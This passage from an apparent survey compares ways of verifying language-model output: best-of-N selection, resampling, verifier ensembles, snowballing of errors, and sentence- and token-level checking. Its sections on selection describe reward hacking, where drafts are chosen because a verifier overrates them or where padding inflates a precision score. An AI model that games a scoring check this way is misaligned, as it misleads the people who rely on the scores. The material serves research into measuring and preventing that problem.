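As with single claims, raising the threshold improves accuracy only if it cuts the pass rate of wrong drafts by a larger factor than that of right ones, and the system then has to draw more drafts. The ceiling in Stroebl's argument is therefore fixed only for a given threshold, and an operator whose verifier gives scores can raise it by using a higher threshold and drawing more drafts. In the example above, right drafts are 9.5 times as likely to pass as wrong ones. On the hard question, right drafts would have to be 171 times as likely to pass for 90% of accepted drafts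 to be right.

The accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as the number of drafts grows, and the verifier's behaviour at its highest scores determines that limit. If only right drafts can get the top score, the limit is 100%. If right drafts are 20 times as likely as wrong ones to get it, the limit on the hard question is about 51%.

For the same average number of drafts, resampling until a draft scores well enough does at least as well as best-of-*N*, provided that higher scores consistently mean a higher chance of being right. Resampling writes a second draft only when the first scores too low, whereas best-of-2 always writes one. However, best-of-*N* can write all its drafts at the same time, and the operator knows in advance how many there will be. When Dorner's group tested both methods on mathematics problems, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, resampling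 did better on small budgets and best-of-*N* caught up on larger ones.

The same experiments suggest that a trial with few drafts may not predict how well a verifier will perform with many. On one set of problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when the system drew few drafts, but their accuracy diverged as it drew more. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. Early gains depend on how well the verifier recognises clearly bad drafts, while later gains depend on how well it separates the very best ones, and a verifier that does one well may do the other poorly.

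### How selection finds the verifier's mistakes

A draft can get the highest score because it is the best or because the verifier overrates it. The more drafts there are, the more likely it is that one is badly overrated. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

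Suppose one draft in 100 contains a false claim that the verifier mistakenly gives its top score. Best-of-10 then returns a flawed draft 9.6% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 63% of the time, so accuracy can fall as the system draws more drafts. Accepting the first draft above a fixed threshold avoids this problem, because the share of accepted drafts that are flawed doesn't depend on how many the system draws.

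Khalaf's group observed such declines with very small scoring models trained on a larger model's preferences. They treated the larger model's scores as the true quality of a response. In some runs, quality rose and then fell as *N* grew, while the small model's scores kept rising. One remedy is to choose a draft at random, giving higher-scoring drafts better odds. In an artificial test where only the top 5% of scores were misleading, this gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-*N* once there were around 50 drafts. To set the odds, the operator needs true quality ratings for a sample of drafts.

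In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 ordinary scoring models on five kinds of task, with 32 drafts per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of drafts were right at least as often as the average draft. The six exceptions were all on MBPP programming tasks. With one of these six models, accuracy peaked when choosing between two drafts and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three others, choosing the highest-scoring draft lowered accuracy from the second draft onward, and the loss reached between 7.6 and 17.1 points at 32 drafts.

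Declines therefore seem uncommon with up to 32 drafts, but they could appear with more. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. A flaw confined to that 1% would barely change the verifier's average accuracy, so an ordinary test could easily miss it.

In factual text, a verifier that counts supported claims is easy to exploit because it also rewards padding. If the draft about Ingrid Solvane also said that Bergen is in Norway and that Oslo is the Norwegian capital, its factual precision would rise from 75% to 80%, but its errors would remain. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same weakness in a method that trains generators on a score based on supported claims. The score rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. Best-of-*N* with the same score would presumably favour padded drafts too, although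 this evidence comes from training, not selection.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) directly measured a similar preference in a test on written explanations. A verifier that could not detect padding preferred the worse of two explanations in 20.8% of pairs because it favoured texts that cited everything over more precise ones.

### Can several weak verifiers replace a good one?

The most encouraging reply to the ceiling comes from Weaver, the weighted combination of verifiers that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built.

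Weaver first turns every verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes and drops the verifiers that seem too poor to help. It uses labels for 1% of the data to estimate *r*, the overall share of answers that are right. It then looks at pairs of verifiers. If their errors are independent, the share of answers that both accept is

*r* × *t*₁ × *t*₂ + (1 − *r*) × *a*₁ × *a*₂,

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the rates at which the two verifiers accept right answers, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ the rates at which they accept wrong ones. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate gives another equation, *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *a*. Weaver can count how often verifiers accept an answer, alone or together, without knowing which answers are right. Three verifiers give six equations for six unknown rates, and 33 verifiers give 561 equations for 66. The system finds the rates that fit these counts best, uses them to calculate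 each answer's probability of being right, and returns the most probable one.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten highly ranked scoring models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
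| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and having a perfect verifier. It also slightly outperformed o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored 86.7% with one answer per question. The simple average gained less than a point, though it used fewer verifiers than Weaver.

Weaver needed a lot of computation, at 35.35 exaFLOPs per question with the full set of verifiers (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Saad-Falcon's group then trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. On the science questions, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation to 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, a reduction of 97%. The paper reports a reduction of 99.97%, which seems to leave out the computation used to write the answers. If so, the full set of verifiers used roughly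 34 times as much computation as the generator. The small model also has to be trained for each task on Weaver's output, so the full system still has to run first.

Weaver's advantage may not carry over to every set of questions. Iyengar used the scores that Saad-Falcon's group released for answers from an older Llama model. On mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, while selection by language-model judges gave about 81%. On a broad set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver gave about 43%, while a single call to one judge gave 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon's group got 72.1% on a smaller selection of science questions with a newer generator, so the results don't directly conflict. An operator would still need to test Weaver on labelled examples before relying on it.

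### Mistakes that no combination can repair

Weaver can only choose among the answers it receives, and for 8.1% of the questions in the main test, none of the 100 answers was right. It also did poorly on a set of competition problems for which the generator produced very few right answers. More drafts can help with such problems, but a rare right answer then has to score higher than a growing number of wrong ones.

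Shared errors are harder to deal with. Weaver treats agreement between verifiers as a sign of accuracy, so two verifiers that have learned the same falsehood look more reliable than they are. Saad-Falcon's group found that the benefit of adding verifiers shrank as the ensemble grew, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

Iyengar's data show how common shared errors can be. Of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and final accuracy hardly changed. On the science questions, however, the vote lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and added up to 4.8 points to accuracy.

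Adding verifiers to a majority vote helps when most of them would reject a wrong answer, but it makes an error more likely when most would accept one. Weighting the votes can still correct the error if a reliable minority rejects the answer, but no weighting can distinguish a false answer from a true one if every verifier votes the same way on both.

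## What is lost when the verdict comes only at the end?

A late verdict has two drawbacks. The first is that if it only passes or fails the whole draft, it doesn't identify which statement to change. A verifier that judges each claim separately can locate the error, even after the draft is finished. The second is that the generator may already have based later statements on an early false one. This damage is harder to measure, and experiments have given conflicting results on how much it matters in ordinary factual text.

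### A verdict without a location

Suppose the verifier rejects the biography of Ingrid Solvane and returns only "fail". One of the biography's eight claims, the date of her professorship, is wrong, but the verdict doesn't identify which one. The system can generate a new draft, or show the generator the failed draft and ask for a better one.

Showing a model its failed attempt can make the next one worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two wrong draft solutions to check before answering. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. On questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B was right 52% of the time with no draft and 18% with one wrong draft. Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points in mathematics. The strongest models lost much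 less. Across four competitions, one wrong draft lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by at most four points and GPT-5's by at most six.

Even when told that the draft was wrong, most of the models still scored well below their results with no draft. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their new solutions also stayed closer in structure to the wrong one. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell, whereas taking the most common of several independent answers raised it. These results come from reasoning tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about factual text. But they suggest that a weaker model told only that its answer failed may do better to start again than to revise.

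### How much rewriting a location saves

In a simple case, an answer has 20 sentences with one claim each, and the verifier never makes a mistake. Each sentence, original or redrawn, is true with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the system rejects the whole draft whenever any sentence is false, it writes 20/*p*²⁰ sentences on average, which follows from the earlier pass-rate calculation. If it checks each sentence before going on and redraws only the false ones, each position takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the total is 20/*p*.

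Other procedures fall between these extremes. The system could stop at the first false sentence and restart the answer, which takes (1/*p*²⁰ − 1)/(1 − *p*) sentences on average. Or it could finish the draft, keep everything before the first false sentence, and rewrite the rest. Errors at each position cause (1 − *p*)/*p* rewrites on average, and each rewrite covers that sentence and all later ones. The average total is 20 + 210 × (1 − *p*)/*p* sentences, where 210 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20.

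| Procedure | Sentences written at 95% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole draft and start again | 56 | 165 |
| Stop at the first false sentence and start again | 36 | 72 |
| Finish the draft, keep the part before the first false sentence, rewrite the rest | 31 | 43 |
| Redraw each false sentence before going on | 21 | 22 |

Most of the saving comes from keeping true sentences, not from checking early. A post-hoc system could also finish the draft and redraw only the false sentences, for the same total of 20/*p* sentences. The gap between 56 and 21 is therefore a reason to avoid rejecting whole drafts, but not a reason to check them before they are finished.

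The calculation assumes that a false sentence has no effect on the ones after it. If it does, correcting each sentence immediately keeps later sentences from building on the error, which would be hard to repair later. As with whole drafts, redrawing a sentence doesn't help if the generator makes the same mistake every time.

### Does one false statement lead to another?

The best-known evidence that an early error can lead a model to make more errors comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The study used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning. ChatGPT was right on only 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on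 only 17%, and both then gave false reasons for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 said that 10733, which is prime, was not prime and gave its factors as 3 and 3577.

In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 10733 is not divisible by 3. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them alone, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues named this pattern "hallucination snowballing", in which a model makes a mistake to stay consistent with an earlier one. But all the supporting claims in this test were false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.

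Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the wrong answers, but those that remained still usually contained snowballed claims. Models that reason before they answer may avoid the problem in some settings. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long, multi-step tasks, found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but that this effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on.

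The questions in the 2023 experiments made the models defend an answer, which long factual texts rarely require, so researchers have since studied such texts directly. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models answer open questions at length and used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported one, by a ratio that rose with model size from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

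Larger models still made fewer errors, with the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one falling from 74% to 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying 29% by the ratio of 1.71 gives that model a chance of about 50% after an unsupported claim. If only the previous claim matters, the overall share of unsupported claims *f* satisfies *f* = 0.50*f* + 0.29(1 − *f*), so it is about 37%. Even if the association were entirely causal, correcting every error before the next claim would lower the share of new errors only to 29%, preventing about a fifth of the errors. For a generator that is wrong 5% of the time after a true claim, the same ratio implies an improvement of only 0.2 percentage points, from 5.2% to 5%.

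The association may not be entirely causal. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence or concern the same obscure event, so a model that doesn't know the subject tends to get several wrong in a row. Chakrabarti found the association even within answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which rules out differences between topics as the explanation, but not differences within a topic.

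He also tested an intervention in which a stronger model scored each possible next token. Where the two models diverged sharply, the system made tokens with unusually large disagreement less likely. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. The result shows that better token choices can prevent later errors, but not how many of those errors the first error had caused, because the stronger model guided the choices.

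### What happens when researchers change the first fact

A more direct test is to change an early statement and see what the model writes next. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o's biographies in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They replaced the opening sentence with a false version, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue. Factual precision in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%. Over all the later sentences, it was slightly higher with the false opening (91.2%) than without it (90.8%).

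Longer biographies contained a larger share of errors, with precision falling from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4o running out of facts it had learned well. Precision dropped more when it kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. Running out of well-learned facts could also explain part of the rise in errors that Chakrabarti found towards the end of answers.

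The two lines of evidence are compatible if the damage depends on what the false statement is about. A wrong birth date in an actor's biography has little effect on what follows about the actor's career, whereas a wrong "no" to the question of whether a number is prime needs a false reason to support it.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers from three models in which a wrong fact was followed by at least one claim that built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

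But a different wrong fact worked about as well as the right one. On the 97 answers where the models continued in both cases, 55% were free of later errors after the right fact and 61% after the new wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The models usually didn't know the right answer, getting it in 2 of the 111 cases when asked the question alone. In Zhang's experiments, by contrast, the models could often recognise the later mistakes.

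The way Sadi and colleagues chose their answers also makes the improvement look larger. Every original answer had to include a claim that built on the wrong fact, so any new continuation was likely to contain fewer errors. The experiment didn't include a fresh continuation from the original wrong fact for comparison. Correcting a date early also can't supply other facts the generator lacks, and almost half of the corrected answers still contained another error.

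### When later text hides the error

Errors that follow other errors can also be harder to detect. In Chakrabarti's tests, semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were almost four times as many of these follow-on errors as first errors, so a verifier that uses high entropy to flag errors would be weakest on most of them. A verifier that looks up evidence should be less affected, because it doesn't depend on the generator's uncertainty.

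The problem may be greater when several models handle a text in turn. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false statements through a four-stage pipeline in which a raw fact became part of an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect them fell by 21.1 percentage points over the four stages. With checks at each handoff, the share of false statements that survived was 42.2 points lower than when the same tools were used only at the end. Checking at each handoff also gave more opportunities to catch each error, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

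Research agents, which search and write over many steps, show a similar pattern. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced chains of errors in these agents. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the work. Early checks therefore seem more valuable for a long research task, where later searches depend on earlier findings, than for a short biography.

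### Checking every token

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, worked out what a system could gain by checking after every token. Their model has three parts:

- The generator receives a prefix and returns a random next token. The cost is the average number of such calls.
- The task is to produce one string that satisfies a given constraint and that the generator has some chance of writing.
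- The prefix verifier accepts a prefix if, and only if, at least one continuation satisfies the constraint.

Their simplest example uses strings of *D* zeros and ones. The generator picks each with probability one half, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. A system that checks finished strings succeeds once in 2ᴰ attempts, and each attempt takes *D* calls, so it needs *D* × 2ᴰ calls on average. A system that checks each token redraws a 1 as soon as it appears, so it needs an average of two calls per position, or 2*D* in total. For 20 positions, that is 40 calls instead of almost 21 million. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20 sentences, but with 50% accuracy.

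Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are hard without a prefix verifier. In one such task, a string is acceptable if it has an even number of ones. The generator picks every token except the last at random, then chooses the last so that the number of ones is odd. The only exception is a secret string of *D* − 1 tokens, after which the last token makes the number even. An algorithm can learn nothing about the secret from shorter prefixes, so it has to try the candidates. The paper gives a minimum of 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls, which is the number of candidates. A search in random order would find the secret after trying about half of them on average, but the work still doubles with each additional token.

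A prefix verifier that fits the paper's definition would not help with this task. Any unfinished string can still end up with an even number of ones, so the verifier would accept every prefix until the last token. To be useful, it would also need to account for what the generator can write.

The other hard task is a version of the knapsack problem in which the model must choose items from a list so that their weights add up to an exact target. Each token records whether to take the next item. Checking a finished choice only requires addition, but finding one is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. A perfect prefix verifier would let the system settle one item at a time, but the verifier would have to determine whether the remaining items can still reach the target, which is the original problem.

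Token-by-token checking can also change how often the system produces each acceptable answer. For example, a generator might write all eight three-token strings of 0s and 1s equally often, when only the seven containing a 0 are acceptable. The verifier accepts the prefix 11, because a 0 can still follow, and then forces the last token to be 0. The system therefore produces 110 a quarter of the time and each of the other six acceptable strings an eighth of the time. This is harmless if any correct answer will do, but it matters if the acceptable answers should keep their original proportions.

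### Going back more than one token

A verifier may notice a mistake only after the generator has written itself into a difficult position. Botta's group therefore tested backtracking with a limited number of corrections:

1. The generator draws a token and adds it to the prefix.
2. If the verifier rejects the prefix, the system erases the last *B* tokens.
3. The generator fills those positions with the token it considers most probable at each point, then returns to random drawing.
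4. After *Q* corrections, the system stops consulting the verifier and finishes the text.

The first experiment used strings of round and square brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order. The researchers trained a small language model on strings with mostly round brackets, then had it complete prefixes with many square ones. The verifier was a single layer that took the model's internal state as input. After training on 792 examples, the verifier classified 93% of test prefixes correctly.

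On prefixes where the generator had previously made a mistake, ordinary sampling completed 33% correctly. Allowing up to four corrections of six tokens each raised this to 92%. The gain was smaller on 10,000 new prefixes that the researchers hadn't selected for earlier mistakes, where corrections of four tokens reduced errors from 240 to 179.

That gain depended on filling the erased positions with the most probable tokens. When the system redrew them at random, it made 246 errors, about as many as without a verifier. Backtracking therefore helped only when it also moved the generator onto more familiar text. This may not work for facts, because the most probable continuation may be a common misconception.

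In the second experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, had to write eight test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. The score was the share of the requested tests that were correct and distinct.

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 4.2 points |
| Backtracking at random | 66.3% | 2.7 points |
| Backtracking with the trained verifier | 71.4% | 1.1 points |
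| Backtracking with a perfect verifier | 71.9% | 2.2 points |

Backtracking took about 3% more generator calls than ordinary sampling. The gain of 5.4 points is only slightly larger than its uncertainty, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The result was clearer when the function had a misleading name, such as "add", where backtracking scored 71.0% and ordinary sampling 60.6%. The perfect verifier was hardly better than the trained one, which suggests that the generator's ability had become the main limit. Erasing ten tokens at a time instead of four lowered the score to 62.2%.

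### Why facts are harder than brackets

A short program can determine whether a sequence of brackets still has a valid ending, but a perfect prefix verifier for facts would already need to contain the answer. Suppose the draft about Ingrid Solvane has reached "She became a professor in 19". A verifier that rejects "5" as the next digit, accepts "6", and then accepts only "3" has in effect supplied the year 1963. With such a verifier, the system could obtain the date by trying digits, and the generator's knowledge would hardly matter.

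Natural language also makes the definition too permissive, because almost any false beginning can lead to a true text. For example, "She became a professor in 1958" can continue "according to one newspaper, but the university gives 1963". A verifier that followed the definition literally would therefore accept nearly everything. A useful verifier has to reject prefixes that could still lead to a true text but probably won't.

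Checking at the end of each sentence is more realistic than checking partway through, because the verifier has a complete claim to compare with evidence and doesn't have to predict every possible ending. But the verifier can still be wrong, and its mistakes now affect what the generator writes next.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives a theoretical result for checks at intervals. The paper tracks how far the generated text has drifted from a reference answer and derives an upper limit on the chance of success:

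chance of an acceptable answer ≤ γ(*L*) × *e*^(−ε*L*).

Here *L* is the number of tokens, and ε is the minimum chance of a serious new error at each token, even if everything before it is right. The factor γ is at most 1 and shrinks as earlier errors make later ones more likely. If a checker inspects the prefix from time to time and replaces any faulty prefix it finds with one that has no drift, γ is at least as large as it would be without the checks.

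Checks therefore either raise the upper bound on the probability of success or leave it unchanged. The result doesn't show how much the bound rises or prove that success itself becomes more likely. It also requires that, at every step, the checker leaves the text no further from the reference than it would otherwise have been. A verifier that changes a true date to a false one breaks that condition.

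The result is most useful where errors can be detected from the text so far. In code, for example, a checker can find a missing bracket or an undefined variable before the program is complete. The quality of a line in a poem, however, may depend on lines not yet written. Factual writing can have both kinds of problem. A date can be wrong regardless of what follows, but it may only become clear at the end whether a biography is misleading. A final check has an advantage in judging the whole biography because it can compare all the parts.

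### Can verdicts on single claims guide a rewrite?

The strongest reply to the complaint about late verdicts is that post-hoc verification can identify the false claim and supply the evidence against it, rather than just return a "fail". *RARR* (2022), which Luyu Gao and other researchers at Google first built on the language model PaLM, was an early system of this kind. In Li and Flanigan's tests, RARR's search-based edits helped weak drafts only slightly and made good ones worse.

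FactCorrector, the system by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, gives the rewriting model more precise instructions. Its verifier builds a network of claims and retrieved passages. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and passages from reliable sources start at 99%. A language model or a specialised classifier estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages agree with one another. The system then calculates a new probability for every claim. It labels a claim true if this probability is above 50%, false if it is below 50%, and unverified if it is still exactly 50%.

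For each false claim, the rewriting model receives all the passages connected to that claim, including any that support it. Building the network takes roughly 1,200 comparisons for an answer with 20 claims and 60 passages.

On 200 questions from VELI5, a test set the researchers built from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, factual precision rose by an average of 21 percentage points across four language models. With Llama 3.3 70B, for example, it rose from 78% to 97%. But the same verifier guided the rewriting and measured the precision, so errors it missed would not lower the score.

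This gain did not come mainly from knowing where the errors were. A model that rewrote the answers from its own memory, with no verdicts or search results, gained 17 points. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen similar Reddit discussions in training. On biographies, memory alone was much less reliable and lowered precision for two of the four models. A model given passages retrieved for the question, but no verdicts on individual claims, gained about as much on biographies on average as FactCorrector, so good evidence seems to have mattered more there than knowing which claims were false.

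Verdicts on single claims were more useful for preserving what was already correct. In another test, Carnerero-Cano's group gave the systems 100 true statements, each with passages for and against it. A judging model found FactCorrector's output equivalent to the original in 60–87% of cases, depending on the language model. With retrieved passages but no claim verdicts, the figure was only 6–13%. The rewriting model can therefore also use a verdict that locates the error to identify what to leave unchanged, although FactCorrector still altered many true statements.

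A human review of 30 rewritten answers was less favorable than the automatic scores. Reviewers judged that FactCorrector had properly corrected 67.4% of the false claims and left 26.4% insufficiently corrected. It had failed to preserve 27.7% of the true claims. The original answers averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones, so a typical rewrite corrected about 1.6 false claims and lost or changed 1.2 true ones. A lost claim may just be missing from the new text, so these aren't all new errors, but the loss is substantial and precision alone doesn't measure it.

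Drafts that were already good left little room for improvement. On historical questions where original precision was mostly above 89%, FactCorrector left precision unchanged or raised it slightly, while competing methods lowered it in most cases.

None of these measurements show whether the rest of the text still fits after a correction. Suppose the draft had continued, "At 37, she was one of the youngest professors in the country." That age assumes she was born in 1921 and became a professor in 1958. If the verifier corrects the year of the professorship to 1963, Solvane was about 42, and the remark about her youth may no longer hold. The obituary might not mention her age, so a verifier that checks claims separately could miss the contradiction or delete the sentence for lack of evidence.

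A post-hoc system can reduce this risk by keeping the text before the first false claim, correcting that claim, and regenerating everything after it. The new sentences then start from the right date. The system generates more text this way than with immediate correction, but less than if it rejected whole drafts. It must also check the new sentences, and it discards any true sentences that followed the error in the original draft.

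## How can verification steer the text while it is being written?

Methods that verify text during generation differ mainly in how much the generator writes between checks. Some check after each sentence, when there is a complete claim to look up. Others act on every token, either by blocking continuations that a knowledge base rules out or by looking for signs of likely error in the generator's internal computations. Waiting longer between checks gives the verifier more to judge but leaves more text to rewrite when it finds an error.

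### Checking each finished sentence

An early system of this kind was *EVER*, by Kang, Ni and Yao (2023). It repeats five steps for every sentence:

1. The generator writes one sentence.
2. A language model picks out the details that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question.
3. The model answers each question with "true", "false" or "not enough information", using either its own memory or retrieved evidence.
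4. If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model corrects it. If there is no evidence, the model rewrites the whole sentence.
5. The system checks the new sentence again, and the generator moves on to the next one.

If a detail in a biography still has no evidence after the rewrite, the system keeps the sentence but marks it "not sure". For a short question, it declines to answer instead. The generator can still build on a marked sentence because it stays in the text.

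Kang and colleagues had people review 300 details that the system had labeled "not enough information". The evidence didn't mention the detail in 65% of cases, and in another 15% it was relevant but settled the matter only with further inference. Another 9% were matters of opinion. The system had mislabeled the remaining 11%, which the evidence did support or contradict.

The next table shows factual precision for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore test. In the last two columns, the generator received retrieved documents before it started writing.

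| Generator | No checking | EVER, from memory | EVER, with search | Documents, no checking | Documents and EVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8% | 46.7% | 76.9% | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8% | 75.2% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 95.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the search results. Supplying documents in advance worked about as well as searching after every sentence, which fits Li and Flanigan's finding that supplying good documents gives most of the improvement that correction can.

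Kang's group attributes part of EVER's success to stopping errors before they spread, but the comparisons don't isolate that effect. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages, EVER gave the exact answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which corrects the reasoning only after it is complete. But EVER searched the documents that come with HotpotQA, while CRITIC searched Google.

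EVER is also slow, taking between 115 and 196 seconds to produce a biography with GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on the version. Kang's group measured 211 seconds for RARR, but Li and Flanigan found that EVER took about twice as long as RARR, so the ranking depends on the setup.

### Repairing sentences with a second model

Streaming-VR, built by Ko and colleagues, uses a small model to verify each sentence and a larger one to rewrite those that fail. The verifier, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, reads the text so far, with a marker before the newest sentence, and checks only that sentence. Its training data came from reference answers, whose sentences GPT-4o rephrased to make true examples and added wrong information to for false ones. When a sentence fails, GPT-4o rewrites it using the corrected earlier sentences and any documents the generator had. GPT-4o does no new search, so any missing fact has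 to come from those documents or from what it learned in training.

The researchers compared Streaming-VR with rewriting the whole answer whenever any sentence failed verification. One test used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and scored how well each response covered those answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and no documents, the score rose from 23.7 to 29.4 under both methods. Streaming-VR rewrote 64 tokens per answer instead of 117, because it left the accepted sentences alone. Across all settings, it rewrote an average of 39.8% fewer tokens on ASQA and 31.5% fewer on a second set, QuoteSum.

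These experiments did not test whether early correction improves later sentences. The researchers split the generator's finished answers into sentences to imitate a live stream. Each rewrite took account of the corrected sentences before it, but the generator never continued from a correction. The savings therefore come from repairing an answer sentence by sentence, which a post-hoc system could also do.

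In live use, the design would have to trade speed against accuracy. Ko's group proposes correcting each sentence while the generator writes the next, which saves time but means the next sentence builds on uncorrected text. To avoid this, the generator has to wait for each correction.

When Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting, correcting a wrong answer took an average of 3.07 seconds with Streaming-VR and 5.98 seconds with a full rewrite. This version hardly improved accuracy. The ASQA score rose from 23.7 to 24.3 without documents and fell from 31.7 to 31.1 with them.

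The rewriting model mattered much more than the verifier. Replacing the Mistral verifier with Llama lowered the score without documents only from 29.4 to 28.3, but using Mistral to rewrite gave no improvement. When GPT-4o rewrote sentences from its own answers, the score dropped from 34.8 to 29.4. The researchers suggest that the model overcorrected answers that were already good.

### Does one false sentence derail the rest?

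Ko and colleagues also measured how often an answer stays wrong after its first false sentence. They call an answer derailed if every sentence from the first false one onward is false. Of the answers with at least one false sentence, 26.3% were derailed on ASQA and 48.9% on QuoteSum. They report the average, 37.6%, as the share of answers with inaccuracies caused by earlier errors.

The figure doesn't establish that cause. An answer whose only false sentence is the last one counts as derailed, although nothing follows the error. Derailment would also be common if sentences didn't influence one another. If each sentence had an independent 30% chance of being false, a three-sentence answer would have a 65.7% chance of containing an error and a 23.7% chance of being derailed, so 36% of the wrong answers would be derailed. For four sentences, the share would be 23%. The answers in the main tests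 averaged only 67 to 161 tokens, so many probably had only a few sentences, and independent errors could account for much of what Ko's group observed.

### Blocking tokens that a knowledge base rejects

A system that checks every token can prevent a false statement instead of correcting it afterward. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, use a large external model to monitor partial answers and resample tokens that look risky. They report higher factual accuracy, with less computation, than methods that compare several complete answers. But the monitor is another language model, so it can also make factual errors.

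Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Truth-Aware Decoding*, propose a stricter rule based on a knowledge base and an "oracle", a checker that accepts or rejects each possible next token. The loop has four steps:

1. The oracle checks every token in the vocabulary against the text so far and the knowledge base.
2. The system discards the tokens that the oracle rejects.
3. It adds the remaining token to which the generator gives the highest probability, then repeats the loop.
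4. If no tokens remain, it stops.

In the paper's example, the vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities of 42%, 28%, 20% and 10%. The oracle rejects the last one, and the system picks the first. The safe mass, which is the combined probability of the accepted tokens, is 90%. When the safe mass is low, most of the generator's probability is on text that the knowledge base rules out. In that case, a second version of the algorithm retrieves more evidence and updates the oracle, and it declines to answer if that doesn't help.

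The method's guarantee requires a sound oracle, one that never accepts a token that would make a consistent text contradict the knowledge base. The text starts empty, so it contradicts nothing at first, and each step keeps it consistent because the system can add only accepted tokens. By induction, the whole output is consistent. Alpay and Alakkad also wrote the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

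A consistent text can still be false if the knowledge base is wrong. It can also be useless. For example, a toy program in the paper that chooses among the tokens "fact", "support" and "filler" outputs "fact, fact, fact". The text can also break off mid-sentence if the oracle accepts no continuation. The paper also proves that if the oracle wrongly rejects a true continuation, the system can't write any text that contains it.

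Building such an oracle for ordinary language is the main difficulty. Like a perfect prefix verifier, it must already contain the facts. The paper describes what its checkers should do but doesn't test them with a language model.

The running time is also an estimate. For 128 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 50,000, the oracle makes 6.4 million checks, which take 256 seconds at 40 microseconds each. The paper then assumes that a quick filter removes 88% of the tokens in advance and that batching cuts each check to 10 microseconds, which reduces the total to 7.7 seconds. Even 40 microseconds is too short for a web search, so the relevant facts would have to be in memory already.

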